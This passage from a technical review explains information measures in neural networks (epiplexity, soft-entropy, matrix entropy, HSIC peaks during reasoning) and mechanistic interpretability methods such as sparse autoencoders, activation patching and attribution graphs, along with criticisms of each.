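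In practice, Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks instead of all programs, and estimate |P| with prequential or requential codes. The random sequences that Morris and colleagues used would score close to 0, because the loss on new sequences never falls. A network can memorise such sequences only by seeing them repeatedly.

They use epiplexity to address three apparent paradoxes. The first is that deterministic processing cannot create information in Shannon's theory, yet the program AlphaZero learned sophisticated chess strategy from little more than the rules. To study this, they used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change according to a fixed rule based on their neighbours. They trained networks to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row. The starting row determines the later row, so the Shannon entropy of the later row given the starting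 row is 0 for every rule.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | quickly levels off |
| 30 | high | close to 0 | does not improve |
| 54 | medium | high | keeps falling slowly |

Computation had therefore produced apparent randomness under rule 30 and learnable structure under rule 54.

The second paradox is that networks can learn different amounts from two variables depending on which comes first, even though the variables' joint entropy is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the final board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is simple, but the reverse is harder. With enough compute, the harder order had higher entropy and epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on it did about as well on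 chess puzzles as models trained on the other order, and much better at judging which side was ahead.

The third paradox is that a model trained to predict data should at best reproduce the process that generated it, and so should need no more structure than that process. In one experiment, each example contained a table of transition probabilities between eight symbols and a sequence generated from the table. Generating the sequence required no inference, but when part of the table was hidden, a network had to use the visible probabilities and infer the hidden ones from the sequence so far to predict it well. Estimated epiplexity was higher in this case than when all or none of the table was hidden.

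More computation can also reduce epiplexity. With rule 54, networks that directly predicted the final row learned more structure as their compute budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate rows gave a shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the simple rule itself.

They also compared natural datasets with equal numbers of tokens. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which more than 99% of the information was unpredictable. This may help explain why training on text transfers to many other tasks. But epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, not whether a particular task needs it. The estimates also depend on the compute limit and on how well the researchers tune the networks.

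### What a bit count leaves out

A bit count does not identify what a network has learned. In the two-bit example, one network could learn to output the first bit and another the second. They could have identical loss curves and therefore the same description length, but they would give different outputs on half of all inputs.

The number of bits a network stores does not show where it stores them. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer from their models, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. This was nearly the same as with the MLP layers, although the facts had to be in different components.

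The bit count also does not show whether the network can use what it has stored. In one version of the biographies, each person had a single fixed text, and the models again stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that models trained on this kind of text could answer almost no questions about the people in it, even after fine-tuning. Models trained on the same kinds of facts in varied wording could answer the questions, though they stored only slightly more bits.

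## What have information measurements shown in language models?

Early tests of the information bottleneck theory used small networks, partly because binning every activation takes too much memory in a large one. A language model with 32 billion parameters can have 64 layers, each with 5,120 activations per token, and using 50 bins would multiply the memory needed by 50. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used an estimator that needs less memory to place full-sized language models on the information plane. They concluded that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, follows the two-phase path the theory predicted.

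### The soft-entropy estimator

The estimator groups activations by direction. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Scale the activation vector at each token position to length 1, so that it lies on a sphere.
2. Choose 100 random points on the same sphere.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the vector and each point.
4. Turn the 100 cosines into probabilities with a softmax, which gives the nearest points the most weight.
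5. Average the probabilities over all positions and take the entropy of the result.

For a vector t and a point wᵢ, the softmax probability is

pᵢ(t) = e^(cos(t,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ e^(cos(t,wⱼ)/ε).

The temperature ε sets how sharply the weight concentrates on nearby points. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so a fixed temperature would make wide models look more evenly spread than narrow ones. Conklin and colleagues set ε to about 1/√(2d ln 100), which gives the exponents a spread of about 3 at any width. They then divide the entropy by its maximum of log₂ 100 (about 6.64 bits) and average over layers, so the value lies between 0 and 1.

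To get mutual information, they repeat the calculation for the positions that share a label x and subtract:

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x) H(T|X = x).

Suppose there are only two reference points and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "sat". The average probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) at "cat" positions and (0.1, 0.9) at "sat" positions. Averaged over both tokens, they are (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy within each token is 0.47 bits. The estimate is therefore 0.53 bits. If both tokens had averages of (0.5, 0.5), the estimate would be 0.

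This estimate is the mutual information between the label and a reference point drawn at random according to the softmax probabilities. The random draw acts like measurement noise. As in the small networks, the exact mutual information may not change during training, so a fall in the estimate means only that the activations' directions have become less specific to the label.

The full input at any position is all the text so far, and most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each position with n-grams, or runs of n tokens. The input label is the current token or the last two, three or four tokens, and the target label is the same number of tokens that follow. The target label can extend beyond the next token because later positions read from this one through attention, so errors in later predictions also shape its activations during training. They used 10,000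 texts of up to 512 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web pages.

Their summary measure, which they call optimality, is

I(T;Y) / I(X;T).

They use the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) as the bottleneck bound, so a ratio of 1 places a model on the bound.

### Expansion and compression in pre-training

The main experiments used OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose at first. With single-token labels, I(X;T) then fell as the prediction loss began to level off, while I(T;Y) stayed roughly steady. Conklin said the path looks like a figure 7 in an interview with the data company Prolific, which Bhatia (2026) describes in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*.

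When labels were three or four tokens long, both quantities fell in the later phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the phrases before and after a position are so statistically similar that a model cannot easily compress one without compressing the other. In image classification, by contrast, inputs and labels are different kinds of data.

The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the expansion but then oscillated and slowly moved away from the bound. According to Bhatia, it had trained on 4 trillion tokens, far more than a model of that size could hold.

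However, size alone does not determine the path. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, behaved much like the small OLMo2 model. In the Pythia family, which trained on only about 0.3 trillion tokens, the order was reversed. The 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little data and that compression requires a good match between model size and amount of data. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not vary size and data independently.

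*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), an earlier study, used different measures to examine how many directions the activations use in OLMo and Pythia models. It found a rapid collapse, then a long expansion, then compression. Memorisation of n-grams peaked during the expansion. These results support a late compression phase, but they also include an initial collapse that the two-phase account lacks.

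### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They correlated the measurements with each model's average score on six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T), single-token labels | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y), single-token labels | 0.08 (not significant) |
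| Optimality, single-token labels | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between a model's activations and a label that marks a response as preferred or rejected. The labels came from Tulu, a dataset that pairs two responses to each prompt. Conklin and colleagues point out that this measurement may partly reflect whether a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because preferred responses are often the more correct ones.

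Optimality predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but its correlation with instruction following was only 0.07. Preference information predicted scores in all four areas, with a correlation of 0.39 for instruction following. Post-training consistently raised preference information in the Llama models and Gemma 3, but not in earlier Gemma models. It hardly changed I(X;T).

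Better models also devoted a smaller share of their measured information to the current token and a larger share to the tokens just before it. To separate these shares, the researchers used the chain rule

I(T;x₁,x₂) = I(T;x₁) + I(T;x₂|x₁),

where x₁ is the current token and x₂ the one before it. The second term counts only what the earlier token adds.

These results are more credible because Conklin and colleagues measured compression on ordinary web text, not on the benchmark questions, so a model could not get a high optimality score merely by memorising the tests. But the 47 models are not independent cases, because models in one family share data and design choices. The researchers also calculated correlations that control for the number of parameters, but other differences, such as training data quality, could improve both optimality and performance. They propose using optimality to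 decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, and leave testing this to future work.

### How close to optimal?

The claim that language models approach optimal compression is weaker than it sounds, because the line used as the bound is generally above the true information curve. In the earlier two-bit example with a noisy target, the optimal T at β ≈ 1.81 holds 0.53 bits about X and 0.32 bits about Y, so the ratio of its information about Y to its information about X is only 0.60.

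The ratio also changes along the true curve. It is 0.53 if T keeps the whole first bit and approaches 0.64 as T keeps almost nothing. A model can therefore raise its score by discarding useful information. This matters for the three- and four-token results, where both quantities fell.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their line is looser than the true curve, but reply that it is enough to illustrate the idea and that computing the exact curve is impractical for natural language. They calculated the curve numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. For the largest, it levelled off at a normalised value of 0.7, while no open model had a single-token I(X;T) above 0.15. This answers the worry that models might be on the flat part of the curve, but does not show that the rising part is a straight line with slope 1.

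With n-gram labels, the line is not a strict limit, because the data processing inequality applies only if all of T's information about Y comes through X. If X is only the current token, T can also contain information from earlier text. For example, if the current token is always a comma, I(X;T) is 0, but T may still contain information from earlier words that helps predict the next one.

Rare labels can also distort the ratio. If every input label and every target label occurred only once in the sample, each conditional entropy would be the entropy of a single vector's softmax probabilities. The averages for X and Y would then be equal, so the ratio would be 1 for any model. This could partly explain why models appear closer to the bound with longer labels. Conklin and colleagues report that estimates for one to three tokens settle after about 5,000 texts. They treat the four-token estimates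 as less reliable and attribute some apparent crossings of the bound to sparse data.

The method cannot measure context beyond four tokens, although the models received up to 512. Conklin and colleagues attribute the unexplained entropy to this longer context. Some of that entropy must come from the estimator, because it spreads even a single vector's probability over several reference points.

The absolute values also mean little. On the normalised scale, 0.15 is about 1 bit, and a useful language model almost certainly carries more than 1 bit about the current token. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to measure the true entropy of the activations, but they argue that comparisons are still fair because every model receives the same texts. The 7-billion-parameter model's path changed in value but kept its shape when they used 50 reference points instead of 100, and when they replaced C4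 with Tulu or with questions from the MMLU benchmark.

These checks make it likely that the change in geometry is real, at least in the larger OLMo2 models, but they do not establish that training finds the best possible compression of text. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares a language model to a JPEG file, which discards colour variations that people barely notice. JPEG's designers chose what to discard, whereas a language model's position on the information plane shows only how much its activations keep by this measure, not which distinctions the model has lost.

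### Matrix entropy and the middle layers

Another measure, matrix entropy, does not need labels at all. Let each row of a matrix T be the activation vector of one token in a prompt, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of TTᵀ. Each eigenvalue gives the total squared length of the vectors along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ, the usual form of matrix entropy is

S(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

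If all the vectors point the same way, S is 0. If they divide equally among four perpendicular directions, S is 2 bits. The formula is the same as Shannon's, but pᵢ is a share of squared length, not the probability of an event. Matrix entropy therefore measures how widely a prompt's activations spread across directions, not the information they contain about the input or the target.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used it to study why middle layers often give better representations than the last one. They took the activations from every layer of several models as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?*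 (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gives the average scores for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks on which the last layer was not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

In Pythia, matrix entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training. Repeating tokens in the prompt lowered the entropy further. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers discard noise and keep the important information.

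Skean and colleagues' own results cast doubt on the idea that the dip in entropy explains the middle layers' better representations. Mamba, which is not a transformer, has a much flatter entropy curve, yet its middle layers beat its last layer by about as much as Pythia's do. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token. Results from image models fit this explanation. Four models with other training objectives did best at the last layer, while AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, did best in the middle.

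### One long vector can cause the dip

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanical cause for the dip in matrix entropy. Many language models place a marker at the beginning of the text. In the early layers, the marker's activation vector suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Matrix entropy depends on squared length, so this one vector dominates the measurement.

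Suppose a prompt has eight tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The matrix entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If only the first vector changes, becoming 100 times longer, the first vector's share of the total squared length rises from 1/8 to 0.9993, and the entropy drops to about 0.01 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let M be the squared length of the marker's vector and R the combined squared length of the rest. The largest eigenvalue is then at least

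M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the marker's. When M is much larger than R, the entropy must be close to 0 even if α is small. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the resulting upper limit almost exactly matched the measured entropy.

They also tested the explanation by removing what the first MLP layer adds at the marker's position in Llama 3 8B. The marker's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the normalised entropy stayed around 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The removal also stopped attention heads from concentrating on the marker, a common behaviour called an attention sink. In models where the long vector develops in several stages, they had to intervene at every stage to remove the dip in entropy entirely.

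This is strong evidence about the cause of the dip, and it weakens the view that low matrix entropy is a sign that the model has discarded noise. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still consider the middle layers a phase of compressed computation, which they suggest helps with tasks such as classification. In their tests, simple classifiers worked best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the model. But next-token prediction kept improving until the last layer, so the best layer depends on the task.

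The objection does not apply in the same way to the soft-entropy estimator, which scales every vector to length 1, so one very long vector counts as a single position among thousands. But this scaling discards any information in the lengths.

Low matrix entropy goes with better performance in some settings and worse performance in others. Skean and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and MMLU performance across the layers of Llama 3 8B, but no such relationship in Mamba2. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. The small model receives activations from a few layers of the large one. Choosing three layers with high combined entropy increased the number of accepted tokens by 1.6 to 2.2% over the usual choice of layers, and a low-entropy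 set did worst.

Changing the entropy during training gives more direct evidence than a correlation. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a method that alternates ordinary training with phases that compress the activations. In a GPT-2 model, it halved matrix entropy and improved the prediction loss by 4.8%. This suggests that encouraging compression can help, but the method changes the whole course of training, so lower entropy may not have caused the improvement.

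### Information peaks during reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps at which a model's activations are most closely related to the correct answer. They tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 competition mathematics problems. They recorded the last layer's activations at each generated token and compared them with the activations the same model produced when it was given the reference answer.

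They did not estimate mutual information directly. They used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which measures whether items that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. For n pairs of observations, it is

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²,

where K and L are tables of similarities within each set, H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With the similarity function they chose, the exact HSIC is 0 only if the two variables are independent. But it is not in bits, and its size depends on the scale at which two activations count as similar. The averages ranged from 0.06 in one reasoning model to 4.04 in another. The formula also needs many pairs, and the paper does not make clear how it obtains them for the curve of a single problem.

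Most steps had low, stable values, with occasional sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues counted a step as a peak if its value exceeded

Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the steps fall. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps, depending on the model. Ordinary normally distributed noise would exceed this threshold about 0.35% of the time, so the lowest figure is only slightly above chance, but the highest is well above it. In the five models they could pair with a version that lacked reasoning training, the peaks were more pronounced in the reasoning model.

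To see what the model was doing at a peak, they converted its activations into the most likely next token. The results were often "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let", which they call thinking tokens. The common tokens varied between models, and those in QwQ-32B included "To", "the" and "we", which have little to do with reflection.

They support the link to accuracy with limits on the probability of error, pₑ. One of them is

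pₑ ≤ ½ [H(Y) − Σ I(Y;Tⱼ|T₁,…,Tⱼ₋₁)],

where Tⱼ is the representation at step j. Each term counts only what a step adds to the earlier ones, so a peak that repeats known information contributes nothing. HSIC at a single step does not measure this addition. There is also a more basic difficulty, because a mathematics problem determines its answer. If the activations identify the problem at the first step, they already contain all the information about the answer in Shannon's sense. The peaks are therefore better evidence that the activations come to resemble those for the answer than that new information has appeared.

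### Does suppressing "Wait" harm reasoning?

Qian and colleagues then blocked thinking tokens during generation by setting their probability to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, but blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. Accuracy sometimes recovered as they blocked more thinking tokens. They noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead. The comparison would be more convincing if the random tokens were as common as the thinking tokens, since blocking a word that the model would rarely use is unlikely to matter.

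In another experiment, passing the activations at thinking tokens through the same layer twice raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, by 20% relative to its original score. The experiment used a list of words to choose the tokens, rather than measured peaks, because finding a peak requires knowing the correct answer.

Two other studies found that models can do without many of these words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar expressions. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems hardly changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocked a list of such words and also reported shorter reasoning with acceptable performance.

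The results may conflict partly because the studies looked at different words. The thinking tokens that Qian and colleagues identified include "So", "Let" and "Then", which are hard to avoid in a derivation, while the other two studies focused on words that express hesitation or reconsideration.

The timing of "wait" may matter too. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability that a model assigned to its answer and compared uses of "wait" before and after that probability jumped. Before the jump, the word usually introduced a new consideration or extended the reasoning. Afterwards, it usually introduced a check of a solution the model had already reached. Blocking the later uses could therefore shorten a response without changing the answer, while blocking the earlier ones could prevent the model from finding the answer. Blocking "wait" only before the jump, or only after it, would test this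 explanation.

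## How does mechanistic interpretability explain a behaviour?

Blocking the word "Wait" can show that a model's answers depend on it, but not which parts of the network produce the word or respond to it. To find those parts, researchers in mechanistic interpretability intervene inside the network.

### Features and superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many of them respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many study features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, a layer's activations are roughly

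T ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

If all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of T with dᵢ is exactly the strength of feature i. A layer can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some directions overlap and the features interfere with one another.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, with directions 120° apart. Each active feature has a strength of 1, and a ReLU removes negative readings:

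| Active features | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are correct when one feature is active, half their true size when two are active, and useless when all three are. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs with an active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, this rises to 57%. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active.

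Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their network had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. This shows that superposition can reduce a network's error, but it doesn't show how much superposition occurs in language models.

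### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does use superposition, its neurons are the wrong units, and researchers have to find the feature directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It calculates

f = ReLU(ET + b) and T̂ = Df + c,

where E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

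‖T − T̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most features to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Some later versions instead limit the number of active features directly.

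Features other than the ones the network uses sometimes give a lower loss. In the three-feature example, when features 1 and 2 are both active, their directions add up to a vector of length 1 halfway between them. Reconstructing this vector from the two features adds 2λ to the loss. A dictionary with an extra entry for the combination could reconstruct it while adding only λ. If "red" and "car" often occur together, a sparse autoencoder may therefore learn a "red car" feature.

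According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, building on decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The label is only a hypothesis about what the feature represents, and it does not establish what the feature does.

### Activation patching

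The basic test of what a part does is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. For example:

- Clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is "John".

The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
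2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one position, with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

A common measure of the output is L, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The effect of the patch is

(L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted).

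If L is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The effect is 0 if the patch leaves L at its corrupted value and 1 if it restores L to its clean value.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. These two prompts differ only in which name occurs twice. A component that detects that the next word should be a person's name would have much the same activation in both runs, so patching it would have little effect even though the answer depends on it.

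Researchers can also copy a component's activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the clean answer depends on that component. This test can miss a component that has a duplicate, because the duplicate still supplies the right information.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a form of patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the clean prompt. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They identified a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes:

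| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the repetition signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
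| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Two of the classes were unexpected, the backup name movers and the negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" hardly weakened, because the backup heads compensated. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads may reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident.

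The explanation is detailed, but it covers the attention heads of just one small model, on sentences built from fixed templates, and includes little about the MLP layers.

### Faithfulness, minimality and causal abstraction

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's score difference between the two names. Other studies count the inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers, or calculate the KL divergence between their outputs.

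The entire network is a perfectly faithful circuit, so researchers also require minimality, meaning that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time doesn't test this well, because removing a backup head has little effect while the name movers still work. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a part v belongs in the circuit if removing v along with some set K of other parts changes performance much more than removing K alone. For a backup head, K can be the name movers.

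Faithfulness and minimality concern which parts of the network matter, but an explanation also has to identify the algorithm those parts carry out. One standard for this, causal abstraction, requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable and changing the corresponding activations always lead to the same output. In practice, researchers run the algorithm on one input but set a variable to the value it takes on another, then make the corresponding swap in the network's activations. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

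The earlier two-bit network shows why swaps are useful. One neuron holds the second bit, another holds the exclusive-or of the two bits, and the output is the first bit. One hypothesis is that the network checks whether the bits differ and flips the second bit if they do. A rival hypothesis is that the exclusive-or neuron passes on the first bit. Both give the right output on all four inputs.

We can distinguish them by running the network on (1, 0) but replacing the exclusive-or neuron's value with its value on (1, 1), which is 0. The flipping algorithm predicts an output of 0, because the second bit is 0 and no longer gets flipped. The rival predicts 1, because the first bit is the same in both inputs. The network outputs 0, as the flipping algorithm predicts.

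### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues analysed whole attention heads. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs are built from features instead, and a program does much of the tracing. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

Researchers first build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing its own input. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes to correct for the difference between the replacement and the original model, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how strongly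 each active feature affects other features and the output. They represent these effects as a graph, which they simplify by keeping only the most important connections and grouping related features by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

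The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model produced "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state.

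Researchers can also learn from a graph that their expectations were wrong. When the model wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features already active at the line break before the second line. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the last moment. Changing the "rabbit" features affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

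Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as a change to "Sacramento".

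Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

### Unstable features and reconstruction error

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one large autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features matched between runs. If sparse autoencoders discovered a network's real features, repeated training runs should find the same ones.

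They respond by treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. This is enough for the Dallas experiment, which depends on what happens when researchers change particular features, but it doesn't support a claim that the dictionary contains everything the model represents.

Another objection is that the dictionary leaves out information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit can require such replacements at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

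Papers often made increases in cross-entropy loss look small by reporting them on a linear scale. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed with measuring the loss in terms of computing power but argued that explanations of individual features matter too. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion is difficult in practice and that nobody knew how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Error nodes partly address this by showing how much of a particular computation the features miss, but they do not explain the missing part.

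### Several explanations for one behaviour

A more basic problem is that more than one explanation can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network, and many of these allowed more than one consistent interpretation.

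They also tested two algorithms by causal abstraction. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then requires at least one to be true. They give the same output but have different intermediate values:

| A, B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
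| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The researchers found 159 perfect mappings across the two, to different sets of neurons or activation values. A swap can therefore rule out a wrong algorithm, as in the two-bit example, but passing every swap does not prove that an algorithm is the only right one.

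Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatic researcher might accept any explanation that correctly predicts the network's behaviour or makes it possible to control. Researchers who want to know which algorithm the network uses need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence. The experiment used tiny networks, so it does not show how many rival explanations would fit a language model. But researchers cannot list all the circuits in a language model, so finding one good circuit gives little reason to think no others exist.

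### A dispute about superposition

In 2026, several researchers questioned whether the field had been right to abandon neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped discover the tangled neurons of InceptionV1, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for them, and blames weak tools and faults in the network's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

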